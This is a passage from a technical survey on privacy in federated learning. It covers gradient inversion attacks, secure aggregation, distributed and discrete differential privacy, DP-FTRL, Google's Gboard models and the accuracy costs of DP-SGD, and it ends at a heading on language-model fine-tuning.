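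Zhu and colleagues found that sending only part of the gradient could defeat their attack. Their reconstructions became unrecognisable when more than about 20% of the gradient's entries, smallest first, were set to zero. Participants in Shokri and Shmatikov's system withheld far more than that, sharing only 10% of their values. But Huang and colleagues caution that a threshold based on a weak attack may not hold against a stronger one. *Learning to Invert* (2022) also objects, for the same reason, to testing defences only against attacks that search for a matching image. It trains a second neural network to turn gradients directly into examples, and recommends this attack as a baseline for judging defences.

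### Whether the attacks work in realistic settings

Huang and colleagues found that the attack by Geiping and colleagues also relied on information that a real coordinator may not have. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch. The attack code gave the attacker the exact means and variances of the private batch, although clients do not need to share them. When Huang and colleagues made the attacker estimate these values instead, reconstructions of 16 small images lost detail, and the reconstruction of a single ImageNet photograph was no longer recognisable.

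But clients often share running averages of these statistics, and Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, show that the coordinator can use them to recover the batch's statistics. With the usual settings, the new running average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's value. The coordinator sent out the old average, so it can compute the batch's value as 10 times the new average minus 9 times the old one. If a mean goes from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch's mean was 0.80. This calculation is exact when the client takes one local step.

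Even with this stronger attack, Valadi and colleagues mostly failed to reconstruct training images from modern networks. They tested under conditions that favoured the attacker: one image per batch, one local step and a known label. Of five ImageNet classifiers in their standard form, only Swin-T, a vision transformer, leaked recognisable structure. Adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction almost entirely to noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when clients trained them in the usual way.

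A failed attack might only mean that the search got stuck. To check this, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps along the line from random noise to the true image, and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. For the three detectors, in 88% to 97% of cases, at least one random step improved the match more than the step towards the true image did. An attacker starting from noise would therefore have had almost no indication of which direction led to the image. However, on small images, two of the classifiers passed this test and still resisted the attack, and at ImageNet resolution the test could not separate vulnerable networks from resistant ones.

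Small design choices strongly affected how much a network leaked. An 18-layer residual network leaked when each block normalised its input before the convolution, but not when it normalised the output afterwards. When Valadi and colleagues adapted the first layers of two transformers to small images, both became fully vulnerable. The researchers warn that common networks for medical imaging, which are often small and work at low resolution, resemble the vulnerable ones, so the results on large classifiers offer the hospitals little reassurance.

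The study also tested only one target image in each setting and excluded attackers with a learned model of what private images look like. Valadi and colleagues cite an earlier attack, GradViT, that used such knowledge to reconstruct full-size images from vision transformers. Their results also don't cover attacks that extend the exact leak from linear layers. In one such attack, the attacker treats the gradients as mixtures of a few unknown inputs and separates them with dictionary learning, a classical technique. *SPEAR++* (2025) improves this attack and removes much of its difficulty with scale, but still describes the conditions under which gradient inversion poses a realistic threat as "poorly understood".

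An honest-but-curious coordinator probably can't reconstruct photographs from a large modern classifier trained with ordinary batches. Whether it can reconstruct data from small medical networks, or text and tables, is still unclear. A failed reconstruction is also weak evidence against lesser leaks. Geiping and colleagues describe inferring an attribute, such as whether a person in a photo wears a hat, as easier than reconstruction, and an update can reveal attributes unrelated to the task. None of these experiments provides an upper limit on what the coordinator can learn, of the kind ε provides for a model user.

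### A coordinator that alters the model

Clients compute gradients on whatever parameters they receive, so a malicious coordinator can send a network designed for that round to keep the examples separate in the gradients rather than to learn from them.

Boenisch and colleagues did this by changing only the weights. They made the negative weights of each unit in a fully connected layer somewhat larger than the positive ones, so that the unit outputs zero for most inputs. Many more units then respond to exactly one example, which the coordinator recovers by division. If convolutional layers come first, the coordinator can set them to pass the image through unchanged. In batches of 100 ImageNet images, the coordinator perfectly recovered 46% of the images, up from 22% with ordinary random weights. The table shows the results for film reviews.

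| Reviews in the batch | Recovered by a curious coordinator | Recovered by a malicious coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 55% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 65% |
| 200 | 13% | 26% |

The coordinator can send an altered network to one client in one round and the unaltered network to everyone else, so training still produces a good model.

Fowl and colleagues instead insert a small layer in which every unit measures the same property of an image, such as its average brightness, but has a different threshold. Suppose a batch contains three images with brightness 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7. A unit with a threshold of 0.4 responds to all three, and one with a threshold of 0.5 responds only to the last two. If the later layers treat both units alike, subtracting one unit's gradients from the other's cancels the two brighter images and leaves only the first.

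Fowl and colleagues placed 128 such units in front of an ordinary residual network and recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet images almost perfectly. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 75.8 decibels, whereas the best earlier search-based attack had reached 12.9 on a batch of only eight. They also used a version of the attack that adds about 1% more parameters to extract one photograph from a gradient averaged over 16,384. They calculated that a well-chosen pair of thresholds isolates an image in about one of every four batches, regardless of batch size. Averaging over more data therefore does not stop a malicious coordinator, although it is the main obstacle for a curious one. A malicious coordinator can still extract an image when a cryptographic protocol reveals only the sum of many clients' updates, though it may not learn whose image it is.

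Clients could inspect a network before training on it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical test of the parameters that detects the known attacks, and argues that with such tests these attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems. This seems reasonable for hospitals, which can run the test themselves, but phone users would have to rely on someone else to run it. A test for known attacks may also miss new ones, and Fowl and colleagues note that their layer can train normally until the coordinator activates it.

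### Compared with an attacker who has only the finished model

Recovering training images is much harder for a clinic that holds the finished network than for the coordinator. Geiping and colleagues describe recovery from the final parameters as a limiting case of their problem that is generally difficult for deep networks without additional information. Suppose the five hospitals train for 100 rounds with 400 local steps each. The clinic sees one set of parameters, which combines the results of 200,000 local steps on all five hospitals' data. The coordinator sees 500 separate updates and knows which hospital sent each one and the exact parameters that hospital started from.

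The coordinator has an advantage because it sees each client's update before combining it with the others. This advantage is greatest when clients have little data, as on phones, where one update may depend on only a few photos. Clients with more data still contribute in many rounds. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists recent attacks that accumulate information over rounds, as well as recent attacks on large batches and on text.

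Regulators have become cautious about claims that federated learning alone keeps data private. In the blog post *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit advised organisations to consider attackers who observe a single client's update, follow the model over time or manipulate it. It advised organisations that find such a risk to combine federated learning with other privacy technologies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and the Spanish data protection agency jointly published *TechDispatch #1/2025* (June 2025). The two agencies warn against assuming that either the data exchanged during training or the resulting models are anonymous, and call for a careful technical and legal analysis in each case.

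An analysis of what model updates reveal can decide whether a project continues. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, the Swedish privacy authority concluded that the providers' local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, although such attacks were not trivial. The providers did not extend the project. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that the specific risks are assessed. The pilot used tables of patient data, and gradient inversion experiments on images offer little guidance about the risks for such data.

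## Hiding each update from the coordinator (2017 to 2023)

Federated learning can leak private data through the updates, all of which the coordinator sees, and through the finished model, which can reveal training data it has memorised. The first differentially private version of federated averaging addressed only the second leak.

### Noise added by the coordinator

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, wanted to train a network that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. Every word a person types is a training example, so one person may contribute thousands of them, and the same secret phrase may occur several times. A guarantee for single examples would protect very little here. They therefore made the privacy unit a whole person, so that neighbouring datasets differ by everything one person has typed. Each round works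 as follows:

1. The coordinator picks each person with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Each chosen client trains on its own data, as in ordinary federated averaging, and scales its whole update down to length C if it is longer.
3. The coordinator adds up the updates, divides by the expected number of participants and adds Gaussian noise.

This is DP-SGD with one person's update in place of one example's gradient, and the moments accountant works as before.

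They tested the method on public Reddit posts by 763,430 users, with a network of 1.35 million parameters. When trained without privacy on 100 users per round, the network guessed the next word correctly on its first try 17.6% of the time. When trained with noise and 5,000 users per round, it did so 17.5% of the time, at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, but training took about 60 times as much computation.

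Large rounds make this possible. With C = 15 and σ = 1, the noise in the average of 5,000 updates has a standard deviation of 15/5,000 = 0.003 per parameter. Over all the parameters, the noise has a length of about 3.5, while the average update can have a length of up to 15. With only 100 users per round, the noise would have a length of about 174.

The 17.5% is an estimate. To save computation, McMahan and his co-authors trained with 100 users per round but added only the small amount of noise that 5,000 users would allow. That training run had no meaningful privacy guarantee. They then calculated the ε that a run with 5,000 users per round would have had. They checked this shortcut once, at a higher noise level, and found almost identical accuracy with 100 and 1,250 users per round.

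In this design the coordinator receives every update before adding any noise. Clipping doesn't hide much either, because it shortens an update without changing its direction, and the gradient inversion attack by Geiping and colleagues uses only the direction.

### Masks that cancel

The coordinator needs only the sum of the clients' updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed a protocol that reveals only this sum to the coordinator. They described it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) and published the full version in 2017. If a language model's gradients reveal which words a client typed, the coordinator using this protocol would learn that someone in the group had typed a word, but not which client.

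Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The arithmetic is modular, so numbers wrap around at a fixed limit like the hours on a clock. Suppose three hospitals each have an update that is a single number, and the limit is 100.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | +58 (shared with the second), +81 (shared with the third) | 151, which wraps to 51 |
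| Second | 30 | −58 (shared with the first), +40 (shared with the third) | 12 |
| Third | 7 | −81 (shared with the first), −40 (shared with the second) | −114, which wraps to 86 |
| Sum | 49 | 0 | 149, which wraps to 49 |

The company learns nothing about the first hospital's update from the 51 alone. Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so any update could have produced the 51. If the third hospital secretly gives the company its masks and its update, the company can work out that the other two updates add up to 42, but not what either one is.

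Phones often lose their connection, and a missing client leaves its masks in the sum. If the third hospital drops out, the company has 51 + 12 = 63 instead of 42. Each client therefore splits its secrets into shares beforehand and distributes them among the others. Any group of clients above a set size can rebuild a secret from the shares, while a smaller group learns nothing. The two remaining hospitals send the company their shares of the third hospital's masks, 81 and 40. Subtracting these from 63 gives −58, which wraps to 42.

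This repair creates a new danger if the third hospital was merely slow. Its 86 may still arrive, and the company could then remove both masks and read the 7. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every client add a second, private mask and distribute shares of that too. If the third hospital's private mask is 25, it sends 11 instead of 86, and removing the pairwise masks gives only 32. The company may ask the others for a client's pairwise masks if that client has dropped out, or for its private mask if it has not, but honest clients never reveal both for the same client.

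The number of clients needed to rebuild a secret depends on how the coordinator might behave. More than half are enough if the coordinator is honest-but-curious. The threshold rises to two thirds if the coordinator may also lie about who has dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients.

Each pair of clients derives a short shared secret from public keys and expands it into as many masks as it needs, because exchanging a million random numbers with every other client would take far too much data. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists the resulting five rounds of messages: advertising keys, sharing keys, collecting masked inputs, checking consistency and unmasking. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit parameters, a client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the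 increase comes from sending 26 bits per parameter, because the sum can be 1,024 times as large as a single update.

The weak point is the key exchange. Phones can't contact each other directly, so the keys pass through the coordinator, and a malicious coordinator could substitute its own. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this because the code for that step is small enough for outsiders to audit, and because an attacker gains nothing by breaking into the coordinator later. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines a newer protocol with secure hardware.

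### What an exact sum still reveals

Secure aggregation does not protect people from model users. Apart from rounding error, the coordinator gets the same sum in every round as it would without the masks, so it trains the same network. A clinic that holds the network can run the same membership inference attacks just as successfully.

The coordinator can also learn about individuals from the sum. If it already knows every update in a round except one, it can find the last by subtraction. Fowl and colleagues showed that a malicious coordinator can design the network so that it can pick out a single image from the sum.

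Running all of training under cryptography doesn't change what model users can learn from the finished model. In secure multiparty computation, the hospitals can split every pixel into random shares and give the shares to servers that different organisations run. For example, 7 can be split into 58 and 49, which add up to 7 if totals wrap around at 100. The servers can add numbers by adding their shares, but need extra messages to multiply. SecureNN, which Sameer Wagh, Divya Gupta and Nishanth Chandran published in 2019, used three servers to train a small fully connected network on MNIST digits. Fifteen passes over the data took about an hour on a fast local network. That was 79 times as fast as an earlier two-server system, but an ordinary computer can train such a network in minutes without cryptography.

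*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) notes that secret sharing leaves the output open to inference attacks. So does homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted numbers. To protect people from both the coordinator and anyone who sees the output, the training procedure run under the cryptography must also add noise.

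### Where to add the noise

Secure aggregation allows a more efficient way to combine the two protections, called distributed DP. Each client adds a little noise to its own update before masking it, and the noise from all clients adds up to the amount that a trusted coordinator would have added under central DP.

The table compares them for a round with 6,500 clients, each of which clips its update to length C. Removing a client means replacing its update with zeros. The last column uses σ = 7 and C = 5, the values Google used for a keyboard model.

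| Approach | Standard deviation of each client's noise | Standard deviation of the noise in the sum | Noise in the average, for σ = 7 and C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP | none | σC | 0.005 |
| Local DP | σC | √6,500 · σC ≈ 81σC | 0.43 |
| Distributed DP | σC/√6,500 ≈ 0.012σC | σC | 0.005 |

The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of 6,500 draws has a standard deviation only about 81 times that of one draw. For a network with 2.4 million parameters, the noise in the average update has a length of about 8 under central or distributed DP and about 670 under local DP. The average update itself has a length of at most 5. Reducing the noise to the central level under local DP would require 6,500² clients in each round, or about 42 million.

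Distributed DP therefore matches the accuracy of central DP without revealing any individual update to the coordinator. But its guarantee holds only for the sum, so a client has almost no protection if secure aggregation fails. A single client's message has a noise multiplier of only 7/81 ≈ 0.09, or μ ≈ 11.5 in Gaussian differential privacy, where even μ = 3 is hardly private.

### Noise in whole numbers

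The masks work because they are drawn uniformly from a finite set of whole numbers. Updates and Gaussian noise consist of real numbers, so they don't fit. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out how to convert them without losing the guarantee. Each client does the following:

1. Clip the update to length C and divide it by a small step size, which sets how fine the rounding will be.
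2. Rotate the update in a random way that all the clients share. This spreads its length evenly over the parameters, so no single entry is very large.
3. Round each entry at random to one of the two nearest whole numbers. An entry of 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise, so the rounding is right on average. If the result is too long, round again.
4. Add noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, a version of the normal distribution that takes only whole-number values.
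5. Wrap the result around at the limit and pass it to secure aggregation.

The coordinator receives the noisy sum, reverses the rotation and multiplies by the step size.

Rounding can make an update slightly longer than C, so the clients must add slightly more noise. The sum of several discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, which earlier work had overlooked. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke proved that the difference is tiny. For two draws with a variance of 3 each, no outcome's probability changes by more than about one part in 10¹². Wrapping is the main threat to accuracy. With a limit of 100, a true sum of 130 would appear as 30. A higher limit makes this less likely but requires more data per parameter. A larger step size reduces the data but makes the rounding coarser. In their experiments, 16 bits per parameter were enough to nearly match the accuracy of central DP.

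The privacy guarantee depends on how many clients actually add their noise. If half of the 6,500 clients drop out after masking or secretly leave out the noise, the noise multiplier falls from 7 to 7 · √0.5 ≈ 4.9. Protection weakens gradually, and a designer can compensate by having every client add more noise from the start. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke contrast this with an earlier proposal in which all clients generated the same noise from a shared secret. A single curious client could have removed everyone's protection by telling the coordinator the secret.

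### Shuffling and noise shared between clients

The shuffle model protects clients through anonymity instead of by summing their reports. Each client randomises its own report, and a shuffler removes the names and mixes the order before the coordinator sees the reports. The coordinator can still read each one but doesn't know who sent it.

*Hiding Among the Clones* (2020) explains why this strengthens privacy. Suppose 6,500 people answer a yes-or-no question by randomised response with ε = ln 2. Under local DP, other people's answers must have probabilities similar to Anna's, whatever their true answers are. One can therefore treat a random quarter of the others as copies of Anna whose true answer is yes, and another quarter as copies whose true answer is no. That gives about 1,625 copies of each kind, and the number varies by around 35 from one survey to the next. To learn Anna's answer,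 an attacker must notice one additional copy among them.

The number of copies shrinks quickly as the clients' own ε grows. *Hiding Among the Clones* gives numerical evidence that, with n clients, shuffling stops helping once ln(1/δ) is on the order of n · e^(−ε). For 6,500 clients and δ = 10⁻⁶, this happens at a local ε of roughly 6. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) links this analysis to an older one, the privacy blanket, in which other people's random answers hide Anna's.

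Shuffling works better for surveys than for training large networks, because each report needs substantial noise of its own and an update's contents can reveal its sender. Shuffling also requires trust in the shuffler, which Kairouz, Liu and Steinke describe as a third party or secure hardware.

Allouah and colleagues propose another compromise, CAFCOR, for cases where some clients may sabotage the training. Secure aggregation makes sabotage hard to detect because the coordinator can't inspect single updates. In CAFCOR, each client clips its gradient and adds a small independent draw of Gaussian noise. It also shares a larger draw with each other client, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. The coordinator sees every noisy update, so it can find the direction in which the updates vary most and give less weight to those furthest out. The shared noise mostly cancels in the average,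 while the independent noise remains and protects people's data from users of the model.

The scheme's privacy depends on which pairwise secrets the coordinator obtains. If no client reveals any, the accuracy for a given ε is close to that of central DP. If all clients reveal theirs, only the independent noise remains and the scheme is ordinary local DP. Allouah and colleagues prove guarantees between these extremes when fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and confirm the advantage over local DP on two small image benchmarks, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The scheme seems better suited to a few hospitals than to phones, because every pair must exchange a secret beforehand and a client that drops out leaves uncancelled pairwise noise in the average.

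### When the coordinator knows who takes part

The ε of 4.6 on the Reddit data depends heavily on amplification by sampling, so it does not hold against a coordinator that knows who took part in each round. Secure aggregation does not hide who took part, because the coordinator still exchanges messages with each participant.

On average, a Reddit user took part in about 33 of the 5,000 rounds. The guarantee weakens to ρ = 33/2 = 16.5 in zCDP, or ε ≈ 53, against someone who knows which 33. It is therefore far weaker against a coordinator that sees only the noisy sums but knows who took part in each round than against a user of the model.

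Amplification is hard to obtain in practice, even against model users. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof requires every batch to be a uniformly random subset of the population. The coordinator can't sample uniformly from everyone because the group of available phones changes from hour to hour.

Researchers are still trying to recover the benefit of sampling. In *Counting on Dummies* (2026), the clients do the sampling themselves and generate dummy entries to hide how many real entries a batch contains. Each client also adds a share of the Gaussian noise. The scheme needs secure aggregation and a layer that makes the clients anonymous, since otherwise the coordinator could see which clients sent something.

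### Noise that cancels over time

DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) does not require sampling. Kairouz, McMahan and their co-authors start from the fact that the model after t rounds depends on the sum of all updates so far. Accuracy therefore depends much more on the noise in these running sums than on the noise in any single round.

With independent noise in every round, the running sum after 1,023 rounds contains 1,023 draws, and its noise is √1,023 ≈ 32 times that of a single round. DP-FTRL instead arranges the rounds as the leaves of a binary tree. Each node holds the sum of the updates below it, plus one draw of noise. To sum the first seven rounds, the coordinator adds three nodes, which cover rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7. For 1,023 rounds, it adds ten nodes.

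An update now affects up to ten nodes instead of one. For the same privacy, each node needs √10 times as much noise, so the running sum has √10 · √10 = 10 times the noise of a single round instead of 32 times. Over seven rounds the tree would give no advantage (3 times instead of 2.6), but it helps more as training gets longer.

This calculation assumes that each client takes part once. If clients return, the guarantee depends on how often they take part and how many rounds pass in between. It doesn't depend on choosing clients at random, so they can arrive in any order. It also doesn't require the loss to be convex.

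In experiments by Kairouz and his co-authors, DP-FTRL was much more accurate than DP-SGD without amplification at every level of privacy. It also beat DP-SGD with amplification when ε was fairly large, and could match it at smaller ε with somewhat more computation. In the first published version, the authors miscounted how often one person's data enters the same node when training passes over the data several times with a single tree. Correcting this did not change the overall findings, but it raised the ε above which DP-FTRL beats DP-SGD with amplification in long training runs.

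The tree is one of many ways to correlate noise across rounds, and matrix factorisation looks for better ones. Let G be a table with one row for each round's summed update, and A a triangular table of ones, so that AG lists the running sums. The coordinator splits A into a product LR, adds independent noise Z to RG and multiplies by L. The result is

L(RG + Z) = AG + LZ.

The size of Z depends on how much one client can change RG, and the error is LZ. The coordinator chooses L and R to make the error small.

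For two rounds, L and R can both have the rows (1, 0) and (½, 1). The coordinator then adds noise z₁ in the first round and z₂ − ½z₁ in the second, which cancels half of the first round's noise. An update in the first round appears in two rows of RG, with weights 1 and ½, so each draw needs a variance 1 + ¼ = 1.25 times as large. The noise in the two running sums has variances of 1.25 and 1.56, which total 2.81, compared with 1 + 2 = 3 for independent noise. The reduction grows with the number of rounds. In 2022, Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues extended the method to clients that take part several times.

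This kind of noise is harder to combine with distributed DP. Subtracting half of z₁ in the second round requires remembering z₁, but the clients in that round are usually not the ones that drew it in the first. A coordinator that adds all the noise itself can store z₁.

### Google's keyboard up to 2023

Gboard, Google's keyboard for phones, was one of the first large products to use these methods. Google had already trained some of its language models with clipping and noise, but without a formal guarantee, because it couldn't sample phones uniformly. In February 2022 it introduced a Spanish next-word model trained with DP-FTRL. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's guarantee, ρ = 0.81, as the first formal DP guarantee for a production model there.

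Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe more than twenty further models, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters each. They set the noise multiplier to 7 and waited for at least 6,500 phones in each round. A timer kept each phone from taking part again for two to six days. They also pretrained the models on public web text, which reduced training by about 1,000 rounds. The privacy unit was all the data on one device, so the guarantee is weaker for a person with two phones.

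| Next-word model | Estimated devices (millions) | Rounds | Most rounds any device joined | ρ | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | no |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | no |
| Spanish (Spain), first version | 4.21 | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | no |
| Spanish (Spain), second version | 4.21 | 1,750 | 4 | 0.52 | yes |
| English (US), first version | 13 | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | no |
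| English (US), second version | 15 | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | yes |

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion gives ε ≈ 5 for the best of these models and ε ≈ 15 for the worst. Privacy is harder to protect in small populations because each phone has to participate more often. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, a phone can go at most about 153 rounds before it has to participate again. The guarantees don't count the privacy loss from a modest amount of hyperparameter tuning.

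The models worked about as well as those they replaced. In live tests, users picked the second US English model's suggestions 0.3% less often than those of the earlier non-private model, and its accuracy was 0.15% higher. In five European countries, the private networks replaced much simpler models based on word counts, and users picked the networks' suggestions 3% to 8% more often.

Google's own server added the noise that these guarantees depend on. Xu and colleagues consider central DP with an honest-but-curious server, not noise added on the phones. For most of the models, the server received each phone's update in a form it could read. According to Zhang and colleagues, the service combined the updates immediately without logging them, and access controls, code reviews and a rule requiring several people's approval kept staff from seeing them. Engineers on a project could open the model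 after each round. A phone's owner had to trust Google to follow these rules and add the noise.

Secure aggregation removed the need for part of this trust for the two models in the table that used it, since the server saw only sums of thousands of updates. It did not strengthen the guarantee against model users. The Spanish model with secure aggregation has a higher ρ than the one without, because some phones took part four times instead of three. The US English model's guarantee improved because its phones took part at most twice instead of seven times. Xu and colleagues found training with secure aggregation notably slower, which made the large rounds difficult.

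The two accounts differ on whether the phones also added noise to the second US English model. Zhang and colleagues list it as trained with DP-FTRL and "SecAgg/DDP", and say that DDP, or distributed DP, slightly perturbs each update on the phone. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues give, the phones clip, rotate and round their updates but add no noise. Both report a ρ of 0.25, and neither gives a separate figure for noise from the phones. It is safer to assume that the published guarantee depends only on the server's noise.

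Outsiders could not confirm that the server added the noise. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their phones to check for secure aggregation, but could not verify what ran on the server. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) had named verifying such server-side guarantees as one of the main obstacles to wider use of federated learning.

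## The accuracy cost, from image classifiers to language models (2019 to 2026)

The private keyboard models had a few million parameters each and were trained on data from millions of phones. With larger networks or fewer records, DP-SGD lowered accuracy so much that many researchers doubted it could train a large network well. Since 2021, researchers have shown that much of this drop in accuracy came from poor settings and from starting with an untrained network. Private training still needs far more data and computation than ordinary training.

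### Noise and the number of parameters

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) explains that the noise DP-SGD adds to a network with p parameters has a length of about σC√p. A clipped gradient is never longer than C. With σ = 1, the noise is therefore about 1,000 times as long as the longest possible clipped gradient in a network with a million parameters, and about 10,000 times as long in one with 100 million. If a batch of 1,000 examples all had gradients of length C pointing the same way, their sum would be about as long as the noise in the smaller network, but only a tenth as long as the noise in the larger one.

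The lower bound on error from Bassily and colleagues also grows with √p. Several groups therefore concluded that large networks would do badly under DP-SGD, and worked on small networks or on ways to compress the gradient into fewer dimensions.

### Rare groups lose the most accuracy

DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others, which average accuracy doesn't show. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, cut the number of eights in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. A network trained without DP-SGD still recognised 97% of the eights and 99% of the twos. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the network recognised 98% of the twos but only 77% of the eights.

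Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the eights to 93%, and so did noise alone. The large drop occurred only when training used both. A batch of 256 images contained two or three eights, which the network fitted poorly, so their gradients were long. The average gradient for the eights reached a length of 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes over the data. Clipping at C = 1 removed over 99% of that length, and the noise then hid much of what remained. Without clipping, the gradients were long enough to stand out from the noise.

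Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and in a sentiment classifier trained on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Group size does not fully explain the accuracy gap. Reptiles were fairly rare in a collection of wildlife photographs, yet the private network classified them well. Larger batches narrowed the gap on MNIST, but they also raised ε because the noise multiplier stayed the same.

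This is a serious problem for the hospitals. Knolle and colleagues found that ordinary training exposes unusual patients the most, so these patients have the most to gain from differential privacy. But a network can learn a rare finding only from the few patients who have it, and DP-SGD limits how much it can learn from each of them. A company that reports only one overall accuracy figure for its pneumonia classifier could miss a large drop in accuracy for patients with an uncommon form of the disease.

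### Hand-made features

Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, showed that private deep networks were less accurate than models using a much older technique, ScatterNet. ScatterNet is a fixed series of filters that describes the edges and textures in an image at several angles and scales. The filters do not depend on the training data, so they reveal nothing about it. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier trained on these features with DP-SGD reached 67.0% accuracy at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and a small neural network on the same features reached 69.3%. The best private network trained directly on the pixels had reached 66.2%, with a much weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 7.53).

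Tramèr and Boneh attribute the ScatterNet models' advantage over deep networks to faster convergence. Good features let the classifier learn in fewer steps, which leaves more of the privacy budget for each step. The advantage did not come from having fewer parameters. ScatterNet expands the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image to 15,552, and the models that used it had more trainable parameters than the deep networks they beat.

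Fixed features limit accuracy. Even without privacy, the linear classifier reached only about 71%, while ordinary deep networks exceed 95%. Tramèr and Boneh added 500,000 labelled images to the private training set and found that deep networks needed about ten times as much private data to overtake the hand-made features, which is more than most hospitals could collect. Features learned from public images worked far better. With a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, Tramèr and Boneh reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.

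### Large batches and better settings

Two years later, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, showed that large standard networks could do much better without extra data. They added five changes one after another to a 40-layer residual network, at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and measured accuracy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images held out from training.

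| Change | Accuracy after adding it |
|---|---|
| None (no normalisation, batches of 256) | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Averaging the parameters over time | 79.7% |

Most image networks of the time used batch normalisation, which would break DP-SGD's guarantee. Batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the whole batch, so Anna's X-ray would affect every other image's gradient, and removing it could change the sum by much more than C. Group normalisation avoids this by computing its means and variances within a single image. Weight standardisation, which rescales the weights leading into each unit, does not involve the other images either.

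Ordinary training often replaces an image with a randomly cropped or mirrored copy to add variety to the training data. De and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy under DP-SGD, probably because it makes the gradients more variable. They instead computed the gradients of 16 altered copies of each image, averaged them, and clipped the average. Each image still contributes a vector of length at most C, so the privacy guarantee is unchanged. If they had clipped the 16 gradients separately and added them, each image could have contributed a vector as long as 16C.

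Averaging the parameters over recent steps smooths out some of the noise. It also uses no extra privacy budget, because the privacy accounting already covers an attacker who sees every intermediate model.

With batches of 16,384 and 32 copies of each image, the network reached 81.4% on the official test set at ε = 8. Abadi and colleagues had reached 73% at the same ε in 2016, using public images as well. At stronger privacy levels, the hand-made features still gave higher accuracy (60.3% against 56.8% at ε = 1). Neither De and colleagues nor Tramèr and Boneh counted the privacy loss from tuning their settings, so all of these values of ε are somewhat too low.

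ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, was much harder. The network trained privately from scratch classified only 32.4% of the test images correctly at ε = 8. Accuracy rose sharply when De and colleagues started from a network pretrained on JFT-4B, an internal Google collection of four billion labelled images, and used DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, meaning further training on the private data.

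| Private data | Pretraining data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 56.8% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | none | not tested | not tested | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4% | 85.6% | 86.7% |

The network pretrained on JFT-4B reached 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning without differential privacy, so a guarantee of ε = 1 lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points.

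### Private fine-tuning of language models

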